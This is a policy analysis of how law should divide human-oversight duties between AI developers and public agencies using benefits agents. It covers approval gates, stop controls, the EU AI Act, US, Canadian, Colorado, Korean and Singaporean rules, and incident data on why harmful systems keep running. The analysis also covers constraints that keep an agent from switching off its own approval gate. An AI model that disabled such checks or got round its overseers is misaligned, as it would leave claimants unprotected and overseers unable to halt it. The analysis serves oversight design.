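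The model also treats safety as a single quantity, so more work by one firm can make up for less by the other. Escalation often doesn't work like this. Hiring 20 more caseworkers won't help if the software has no way to hold a suspension until one of them has seen it. Where the agency can't supply what the developer leaves out, a rule that binds only the agency will probably lead it to break the law or not use the agent. This strengthens the case for binding both, though it follows from how escalation works and not from the paper's proofs.

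The law should therefore require developers to supply configurable escalation controls with any agent they sell to public bodies for decisions about individuals. Developers should also have to provide the information needed to configure the controls, but the agency should choose any settings above the legal minimum. Developers will pass on the cost, which is $12,000 per agency based on the earlier figures, excluding the work of connecting the controls. Most of this is money that an agency would otherwise spend less efficiently on its own.

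### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some evidence about whether harmful systems keep running because nobody can stop them or because nobody is authorized to. Stopping a system is different from escalating to a human, but both require a technical means and a person with the authority to use it.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

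His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. It influenced bail and sentencing for years after researchers and litigants had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it. Of the 241 stops that did happen, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from institutions, through company withdrawals, official orders, and action by courts and infrastructure companies.

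The pattern in these totals does not hold for agentic systems. Among those where a stop was possible but absent, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. If benefits agents resemble these systems, a legislature should not focus on giving people authority at the expense of what developers build, because a law that only tells agencies to keep control will leave them without the tools to do it.

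That comparison rests on very little evidence about software. Perez counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted with limited supervision, so the 30 cases include only 6 software agents, along with 15 vehicles and 8 robots. Stopping a car safely in traffic is much harder to engineer than holding a payment. For economic harms, the type closest to a lost benefit, authority was missing in 128 cases and technology in 11. A benefits agent is agentic and can cause economic harm, so the data do not establish which of the two patterns it would follow.

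The coding is also uncertain. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He has no figure for how often the models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing. His rules also counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as gaps in legal authority, so the total of 506 is higher than it would otherwise be. The breakdown by type of system was exploratory because he had not planned it as a test before seeing the data.

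The 340 cases in which someone could have acted and did not are at least as relevant to public bodies. Even if a law requires a good approval gate and gives officials clear authority to use it, the gate will fail if no particular person is assigned to do so. The person assigned may also be unable to judge the cases well, which is the legal scholar Ben Green's objection to many human-oversight rules. Whether that person can judge them well should be tested.

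### Duties that nobody carries out

Splitting the duties creates a new risk that neither party does a task because each thinks it is the other's. In the weekend suspensions, the supplier thought that switching on the gate was the agency's job, and the agency thought the supplier had done it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and argue that agents make it worse by widening the gaps between what the model developer, the system developer and the deployer know. They also argue that making developers disclose information doesn't solve it. An agency can receive a 200-page manual that mentions the gate's default setting on page 140 and still launch with the gate off.

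After something goes wrong, each party can blame the others or the software. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depends mainly on fault, an agent's designers and operators may cite its autonomy to escape liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might approve a suspension because the handoff screen left out a letter from the claimant. If the law punishes only her, the supplier has little reason to fix the screen.

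The same work draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. So the least-cost avoider should have the main duty for each task, but the others shouldn't be free to ignore it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) recommends that developers state clearly what role each party plays, to prevent gaps in responsibility. That helps, but a developer that writes the statement alone may give itself the easy roles, so the law should assign the main ones.

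Naming one responsible party isn't always enough. Suppose checking the gate before launch takes an hour and costs $50, and there is a 2% chance that the gate is off. If it is, twenty wrongful suspensions at $5,000 each would do $100,000 of harm, so the expected loss from skipping the check is $2,000. Because that is more than $50, both the supplier and the agency would be careless under Hand's rule if they skipped it. But each may leave the check to the other because either can do it cheaply.

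The law can address this by giving each of them different duties. The supplier must deliver the gate switched on for suspensions and warn the agency before any update that might affect it. Before launch, an agency official tries to suspend a test payment without approval and records whether the payment system blocks the attempt. The official repeats the test after every update, and once a month even if the supplier has announced none. If the agency forgets a test, the gate should still be on. If the supplier installs an update without warning and the gate stops working, the monthly test will reveal the fault, though by then up to a month of suspensions may need review.

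## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already divides human oversight between two parties. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the public agency, must assign people who are able to do so. The Act does not list the cases that must go to a person, so the provider and the agency still have to write most of the escalation protocol themselves.

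### Why the benefits agent counts as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This includes an agent that adjusts and suspends income support. Point 5(a) also covers systems that others use on an authority's behalf, so it would still apply if the authority hired a private company to run the agent.

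An agent can be high-risk even if a caseworker approves every suspension, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. At most, human involvement can help the provider show that the system does only minor work, such as a preparatory task, which the Act may exempt. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

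The draft also covers agents made of several parts. A supplier could split the benefits agent into separate modules for reading letters, comparing addresses and proposing the new payment, then describe each as clerical. The European Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system if together they influence the decision about a claimant. A separate tool that only forwards letters to the right office might still be exempt if its output does not materially affect how a caseworker examines a case.

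These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What the provider must build and explain

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people whom the deployer assigns must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
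- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The supplier of the benefits agent could build in an approval gate or tell the agency to make its payment system reject unapproved suspensions. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A supplier that built in no measures and relied on the manual would have trouble defending that choice for an agent that can stop someone's income.

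Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. Perez notes that the provider must also assess those measures in its technical documentation before the system goes on the market. However, the only technical measures the Act names in that requirement are ones that help people interpret the output. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider must also disclose how performance varies between relevant groups. An agency could use this information when it sets its thresholds.

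Under these rules, responsibility for the weekend suspensions described earlier would depend largely on the supplier's instructions. If the supplier instructed the agency to switch on the approval gate and the agency did not, the agency failed to follow the instructions. If the supplier left the setting out, it failed to describe an oversight measure. The instructions must also be comprehensible, so a supplier that mentioned the setting once in a 200-page manual might be at fault.

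Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers mostly assess their own compliance and that the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. No regulator approves the system before it goes on sale. The CE marking on a high-risk system is the provider's own statement that the system complies, so an agency should not take it as proof that someone independent has tested the approval gate.

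### What the agency must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the closest the Act comes to a staffing rule, but it does not set a number of staff. The benefits agency could comply with either 11 or 42 caseworkers, though a regulator might question whether oversight is effective when cases wait for months.

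The agency must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the agency has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces these rules. For example, an agency that discovers its agent has been suspending payments without approval cannot keep using it while waiting for the provider's next update.

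Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must specify oversight measures, but deployers have only a general duty to follow instructions, which does not clearly oblige them to set up complex oversight. Article 26(3) supports a reasonable counterargument. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if implementing those measures is optional. But the Act never states the duty outright, so anyone drafting a similar law should add a sentence that does.

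Article 27 also requires public bodies to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most Annex III systems. The agency must identify the groups that the agent is likely to affect and the specific harms they face. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A written escalation protocol would provide much of the information the benefits agency needs for the assessment. The assessment would also make it harder for the agency to claim it had no duty to set up the oversight its supplier specified.

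Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that an occasional assessment suits agents, whose behaviour may change between assessments. The agency has to update its assessment when circumstances change, and should treat a new underlying model as a change in circumstances.

The Act requires the agency to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and to explain the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. It does not give claimants a general right to have a person decide their case, although data-protection law sometimes does.

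### What the text leaves out

The Act does not list escalation triggers or expressly require controls to be configurable. The table shows how far the Act's text supports some of the controls the benefits agency needs.

| Control | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Overseers can override or reverse an output | Whether a suspension must wait for them |
| Adjustable threshold | Oversight must match risk, autonomy and context | Whether there is a threshold, and who can change it |
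| Handoff | Overseers can interpret the output | What case history the caseworker receives |
| Default when nobody answers | None | How long a case can wait, and what happens to the payment meanwhile |
| Route to a person | None | Whether a claimant who asks for a caseworker gets one |
| Stop | Overseers can halt the system in a safe state | What a safe state is, and who may restart the system |

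The EU AI Act's one firm rule on approval applies to deployers that use AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. They may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no similar rule for when an agent is about to stop a claimant's payment.

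A provider could probably comply without offering the agency any settings. For example, it might sell an agent that always sends suspensions to a caseworker. Another provider might let the agent suspend payments immediately and give caseworkers a button to reverse the decision. The second design looks much weaker, because someone could lose their tenancy before a caseworker restores the payment three weeks later. A regulator could reasonably find this oversight ineffective, but it would have to argue the point, since Article 14 does not require approval before a suspension.

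Article 14 can plausibly be read as implying a duty to supply adjustable controls. It requires oversight to suit the context of use, and because no single threshold suits every agency, letting each agency adjust the controls may be the only way to comply. However, a legislature that wants adjustable controls should not rely on a court to adopt this reading.

The Act's preamble comes closer to a fixed minimum. Perez quotes its statement that systems should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Such constraints would stop an agent from switching off its own approval gate, but they would not stop an agency manager from switching it off to clear a long queue. The preamble also creates no duties of its own, though it helps to interpret the Act.

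### When the agency becomes the provider

If the benefits agency builds an agent under its own name on a general-purpose model, it is both provider and deployer, even if the system is only for its own use. This follows from the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The agency must design and document the oversight and assess the system's compliance as provider, and train caseworkers and carry out the impact assessment as deployer.

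The company that trained the model still has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including giving the agency the information it needs to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues think these disclosures are not detailed enough for hands-on oversight of an agent. The agency can build an approval gate without them, but if confidence scores become unreliable after the company updates the model, the agency may struggle to find out why.

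An agency that buys a finished product can also become the provider. Article 25 sets out three ways this can happen.

The simplest way for an agency to take on a provider's obligations is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. It may do this without noticing if it renames its supplier's agent so that claimants recognise it. In this case the contract can leave the obligations with the supplier, so the agency should settle who holds them before it changes the name.

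An agency also becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Configurable controls help agencies avoid this. If the supplier has assessed the agent with confidence thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99, an agency that moves the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 is using the product as planned. But if the agency's engineers remove the approval gate from the code, the agency may become the provider of a non-compliant system.

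The third way is to give a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose. An agency might buy a general office assistant and start using it to decide reports of changed circumstances. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one by supplying information and technical access. But under Article 25(2), the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency could then have all the provider's duties but very little of the documentation needed to fulfil them.

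How the supplier advertised the assistant could change that result. Under the European Commission's draft, a product counts as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against providers of broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar. If the supplier's brochure showed the assistant processing benefit claims, the supplier would probably be the provider after all, so an agency should keep a copy of the brochure.

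Outsourcing the technical work does not remove the deployer's duties. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission, in final guidelines on a different part of the Act, described a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deploying a system and for how people use it, even without technical control. An agency would therefore still be a deployer if its supplier ran the agent on the supplier's servers.

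### Dates, guidance and standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says both dates are fixed, even if technical standards arrive late. The duties have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. One duty that matters to claimants has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

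A high-risk system that enters service before the new date normally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030 in the European Commission's draft. The Omnibus adjusted this transitional rule and was adopted after the draft was written, so an agency should confirm the date in the amended Article 111(2).

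An agency that launches its agent in November 2027 and counts on having until 2030 to comply would be taking a risk, because suppliers often replace the model an agent runs on. If the supplier does so in March 2028 and the change counts as significant, the Act would apply from that point. The agency would have to arrange oversight at short notice, and might find that the product lacks the controls it needs.

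Much of the official guidance is still missing. The European Commission extended its consultation on the draft guidelines on classification to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. It does not appear to have published one by early December. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which matter more for escalation, and is preparing others on Article 25.

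Gardhouse and colleagues reported that the technical standards for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026. The most relevant is EN 18229-1, which is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A buyer should therefore check for the listing before relying on a supplier's claim that its product meets the standard.

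Even a published standard may leave the hardest choices to the agency. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the standard covering accuracy describes ways to measure performance but sets no level of accuracy that a system must reach before it can be sold. If the oversight standard takes the same approach, it could describe how to measure missed escalations without specifying how many are acceptable.

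### Whether people can follow and halt an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes more control over agents than people may have. They read its list of abilities as presupposing that overseers can understand what a system is doing in real time, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. But an agent can work faster than anyone can read. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there isn't one.

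Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, through appropriate and proportionate measures, but it does not use the words "real time". The benefits agency's approval gate provides this oversight for suspensions without anyone watching the agent work, since a caseworker can spend 15 minutes on a decision the agent reached in seconds. She does not need to follow the model's reasoning either, because she has to judge whether the records justify stopping the payment.

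This answer does not cover failures to act, because an approval gate cannot catch them. If the agent wrongly leaves payments unchanged for 300 claimants who have lost their jobs, the agency may find the pattern only weeks later in a random sample. The criticism is strong for failures like this. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance, but a caseworker who sees one case at a time has little chance of doing so. The agency would need someone to study samples and trends across the whole caseload.

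The Act also doesn't define the "safe state" in which a system should halt or explain how to reach one, as Perez points out. For the benefits agent, it could mean that payments continue at their current rate, pending changes do not take effect, and the system saves every open case. The provider and the agency should agree on the definition in writing, because an engineer might otherwise consider the system safe once the program has closed, even if that stops the night's payments.

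### Who can use the stop

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that the EU AI Act is one of only three with binding provisions for stopping a system in operation. However, he finds two faults in how the Act distributes the power to stop a system.

If a company relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes on the provider's duties, and the company that trained the model and still runs it ceases to be the provider. The original company must cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but the Act requires this for assessing compliance, not for stopping the system. The duty to provide a working stop can therefore move to the party less able to halt the system.

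This could happen to the benefits agency if it renamed an agent that runs entirely on the supplier's servers. The agency could not shut down those servers or the model, but it could cut the agent's access to the agency's systems. So the shift does less harm to an agency that controls its own records and payments than to one that has outsourced them too. An agency that has outsourced them needs its supplier to be obliged to halt the agent when told to, whichever of them is legally the provider. It does make some sense to hold a party responsible for changes that only it knows about.

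Perez also objects that no public authority may use the built-in stop, because the Act leaves it to the deployer's overseers. In the benefits example, those overseers are public officials, but they work for the body that made the mistake, which may be saving money because of it. If they refuse to use the stop, no outside regulator can use it instead.

A regulator can require the agency or its supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling it. These powers are slower, because the agency or supplier may have up to 15 working days to comply. If the agent suspends 1,000 payments a month and the approval gate is broken, about 750 more claimants could lose their payments in that time. Under Article 26, the agency should already have suspended the agent, but the regulator's powers matter most when an agency has not done what it should.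 Perez adds that the Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

A remote switch for the regulator would need a connection to every agency's systems, which attackers would try to exploit. The regulator might also halt an agent without knowing that thousands of people were waiting for an increase. A better rule would let the regulator order an agency to block one kind of action, such as suspensions, within a few hours. The agency would then have to try a test suspension and report that the payment system had blocked it.

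## What other laws require of public bodies and suppliers

Most laws on automated public decisions bind the public body but not its supplier. The EU AI Act binds both, as do newer laws in Colorado and South Korea. None of the rules below requires a developer to supply an approval gate or a threshold that the agency can adjust. Several also guarantee human involvement only after the decision, so a benefits agency could comply and still stop a claimant's payment before anyone had looked at her case.

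### The US federal memorandum

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration, but not state or local ones. It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that a system that decides claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact.

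An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight suited to the use and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them.

The memorandum does not specify which actions must wait for a person. If the benefits agency were federal, it could have a caseworker approve every suspension, or argue that spot checks and a quick appeal were enough. Claimants would be much worse off under the second arrangement.

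An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The second ground is a weakness, because an agency with a large backlog could describe human review as such an impediment. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, which at least lets claimants' advocates see that the agency has relied on that ground.

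OMB oversees compliance. A claimant generally can't sue an agency for breaching an OMB memorandum, although she may be able to challenge the agency's decision under other laws. A later administration can replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific about when a person must decide. It binds federal departments, which must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The result places the system at one of four levels, depending on how serious its effects are and how hard they would be to reverse. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision.

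A department can't avoid this minimum by adjusting a confidence threshold. But the level applies to the whole system, and the benefits agent's actions range from harmless to very serious. At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision on all 100,000 monthly reports, including every change of address within the same town. At Level II, the directive would let the agent suspend payments without a person's approval. The agency could try to avoid both results by running address changes and suspensions as separate systems, each with its own assessment.

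A department that wants to save on staff has an incentive to answer the questionnaire optimistically. The directive counters this by requiring departments to publish their assessments and to seek peer review for systems at Level II and above.

The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line. The directive does not bind suppliers, but it requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, so the department has to obtain that right in the contract. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive, deals with departments that break it. Each department must also give claimants a way to challenge its decisions.

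### Data-protection law in the EU and the UK

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. Suspending someone's income support clearly has such effects. People can enforce this right themselves.

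The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two, the person has a right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need the third, where the GDPR requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. A claimant's access to a caseworker therefore depends partly on how her national legislature wrote the law.

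Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data-protection authorities have advised that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. A caseworker who approves hundreds of suspensions an hour would not meet that standard. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 where a lender drew strongly on it. A company that scores benefit claims under its own control could therefore come within Article 22 even if a caseworker signs every decision letter.

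Article 22 applies to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This is usually the agency. A supplier that processes data on the agency's instructions has other duties under the GDPR, but Article 22 does not require it to build a way for caseworkers to intervene. Enforcement is stronger than under the North American rules because a claimant can complain to the data-protection authority, go to court and seek compensation.

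The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate proposal from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Anyone basing a rule on Article 22 should check whether the rewording has become law.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which a benefits agency will often hold.

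The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the standard could change without a new Act. Like Colorado's law, the UK Act lets an agency suspend a payment before offering a caseworker.

### Instructions and review in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. It applies when automated technology materially influences a decision in certain areas, including public benefits and essential government services.

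The developer must tell each deployer the system's intended uses and known limitations, and provide instructions for monitoring it and for "meaningful human review". It must also tell deployers about material updates, including changes to default settings that are likely to affect the system's performance. If an update switched off the benefits agent's approval gate, the supplier would probably have to notify the agency. But the law requires this notice only within a reasonable time, so it could arrive after the agent had spent a weekend wrongly suspending benefits.

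In August 2026, the state's first draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added that the developer's instructions should include whatever the deployer needs to control, modify and adjust the system. This is as close as the Colorado texts come to configurable controls, but it covers documents, not software, so a developer whose agent has no adjustable threshold would have nothing to explain. The draft also uses "should" here, but "must" for several of the developer's other duties.

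Byte Back (2026), a law blog, notes that the August draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, which build products on other companies' technology. The benefits agency's supplier is one, because it built its agent on another firm's language model. The supplier would have to obtain the model developer's documentation and pass it on, but there may be none. The law does not cover a general conversational model if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. The developer of such a model does not have to provide instructions, so the system developer has to find out for itself how the model fails.

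The deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days the decision, the system's part in it and the person's rights. If the person then asks, the deployer must offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Under the law's definition of that review, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. An agency could use this definition to design its approval screens, because a caseworker who sees only the agent's recommendation could not meet it.

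The explanation can come too late. A claimant whose payment stops on 1 March might not learn that she can ask for a caseworker until the explanation arrives on 31 March, when she could already be behind on her rent. The August draft would have required a clearly labelled link to the request form, a way to submit requests at any hour, and regular monitoring by someone able to process them. These are sensible safeguards against requests going unread, but they don't keep the payment running.

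The Attorney General alone enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must first give the developer or deployer 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. If the benefits agency suspended 1,000 payments a month and offered no reviews, about 2,000 claimants could be affected during those 60 days. The law gives them no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place.

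Enforcement may also start late. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over Colorado's earlier AI law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The replacement law drops the anti-discrimination duties at the centre of that lawsuit. But a federal court had already ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the earlier law or any amendment to it until he had finished the new rules and the court had ruled, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), published in May. Unless the court has since lifted that order, the duties could begin in January with nobody able to enforce them.

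### Whether a Colorado state agency is a deployer

The law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys the technology. That wording describes a software company better than a benefits office, and the law neither names state agencies nor exempts them.

The strongest reason to think that agencies are deployers is that the law covers eligibility and renewal decisions for public benefits, most of which agencies make. If only private contractors counted as deployers, that language would still have some effect, but the law would not reach much of what it seems to describe.

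State officials have also prepared as if the rules apply to them. According to the fiscal note, the governor's staff may have to make sure state agencies comply. Analysts had assumed that the 2024 law would not affect existing state systems because those systems followed fixed rules written by people. They did not claim that agencies were exempt. The state's technology office has since catalogued software with newer AI features and worked to bring it into line with the 2024 law. None of this binds a court, and fiscal notes are cost estimates written by legislative staff.

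On balance, an agency should assume that it is a deployer. An agency that is not a deployer also loses a protection, because the developer owes instructions only to deployers. The supplier could then sell it a benefits agent without any guidance on human review.

Some public bodies are largely exempt. Most of the law does not apply to organisations that US health-privacy law treats as "covered entities", or to contractors when they provide services to those organisations. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is covered because it is a health plan. A Colorado agent that handled Medicaid renewals might therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to one handling income support.

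The phrase "commercially reasonable" is also a problem because the law doesn't define it and a benefits agency has no commercial income to weigh against the cost of review. An agency with 11 caseworkers might claim that it could not reasonably review every complaint. A clearer rule would require public bodies to review every suspension that a claimant disputes and to provide the staff to do so.

Enforcement against an agency would also be awkward, because the Attorney General's office gives state agencies legal advice and could have to investigate a department it is advising. An independent auditor with the power to publish findings would reduce that problem.

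### The October draft and its critics

The Department of Law must adopt rules on adverse-outcome notices and human review by 1 January 2027. It published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups and privacy advocates both wanted changes, mostly opposing ones.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the test for whether a system "materially influences" a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). According to Crenshaw, the draft rules presume influence if an output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the test confuses correlation with causation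 and weakens the incentive to use human reviewers, because a careful reviewer who happens to agree with the system still triggers the presumption.

He is right that agreement proves little. In the earlier staffing example, where the benefits agency escalated a fifth of its reports, a caseworker who never made a mistake would have agreed with the agent 91% of the time, and one who approved everything without reading it would always have agreed. Most outcomes would be the same for both, so it is reasonable to expect the agency to keep evidence of what its caseworkers examined. The consequences of failing to rebut the presumption are also modest, since the agency then has to give the claimant notices and offer her a review.

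The Chamber also finds the draft's section on human review too prescriptive. Crenshaw writes that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output, and these two conditions do the most to prevent automation bias.

The Chamber's complaint about timing is stronger. Final rules may appear only shortly before they take effect, and the department has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" in the meantime. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind future enforcement. He asks for at least 12 months to comply or, failing that, staged deadlines starting with the most important duties, such as human review. Staged deadlines would suit public agencies, which may need a new budget before they can hire reviewers, but claimants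 would wait longer for the remaining protections.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, joined two other organisations in filing comments that called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. Before the first draft, EPIC had asked the department to require risk assessments before deployment and to clarify the limits of the right to correct violations. A prior assessment would help with escalation because it could reveal a missing approval gate before the agent suspended anyone's payment. Colorado's law as passed does not expressly require one.

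### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and is binding. It applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products or services using it, and its definition of these businesses can include state bodies. Its "high-impact" category covers systems that public bodies use for decisions affecting people, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a public service.

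Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records of these measures. The Act does not list the decisions that must go to a person. AI Government24, the Korean assistant described earlier, recommends services and leaves the application to the user, so it may not count as high-impact yet. An agent that decided whether an applicant qualified would fit the category much more clearly.

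The science ministry can investigate operators and order them to correct violations. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large supplier could easily afford that sum, so for now the prospect of losing government contracts may matter more.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from January 2026, is voluntary. It comes closer than the Korean Act to an escalation protocol, because it recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as one that is high-stakes or irreversible. In his comparison of public frameworks, Wang reads it as keeping deployers accountable for their agents. A public body could make the checkpoints binding by contract, but a claimant could not rely on the framework if the public body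 ignored it.

### A compulsory protocol for chatbots

Some laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, already require a complete protocol for one kind of emergency.

California's statute, for example, has since January 2026 barred companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a user expresses such thoughts, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The company must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

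The statute therefore fixes both when the company must refer a person and where it must refer them. The company can choose how to detect a person at risk, but it can't run the service without the protocol. This duty is much firmer than a general requirement for human oversight. Legislators could write it because they agreed on a narrow danger and crisis lines already existed to take the calls.

Colorado's chatbot law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to create protocols for responding to suicide and self-harm, and to report annually to the Attorney General, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The August draft defined "repeated or severe crisis indicators" as signs of risk that recur across a user's conversations or reach a heightened level on a scientifically validated measure. Its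 examples included a question about self-harm from a common depression questionnaire.

Such a measure gives the trigger a threshold that an outsider can check. But clinicians designed many of these tools as questions for a person to answer. A chatbot that infers the answers from casual conversation may be less accurate, so its operator should test that use separately. A count of referrals would not reveal the problem, because it leaves out everyone the chatbot failed to recognise.

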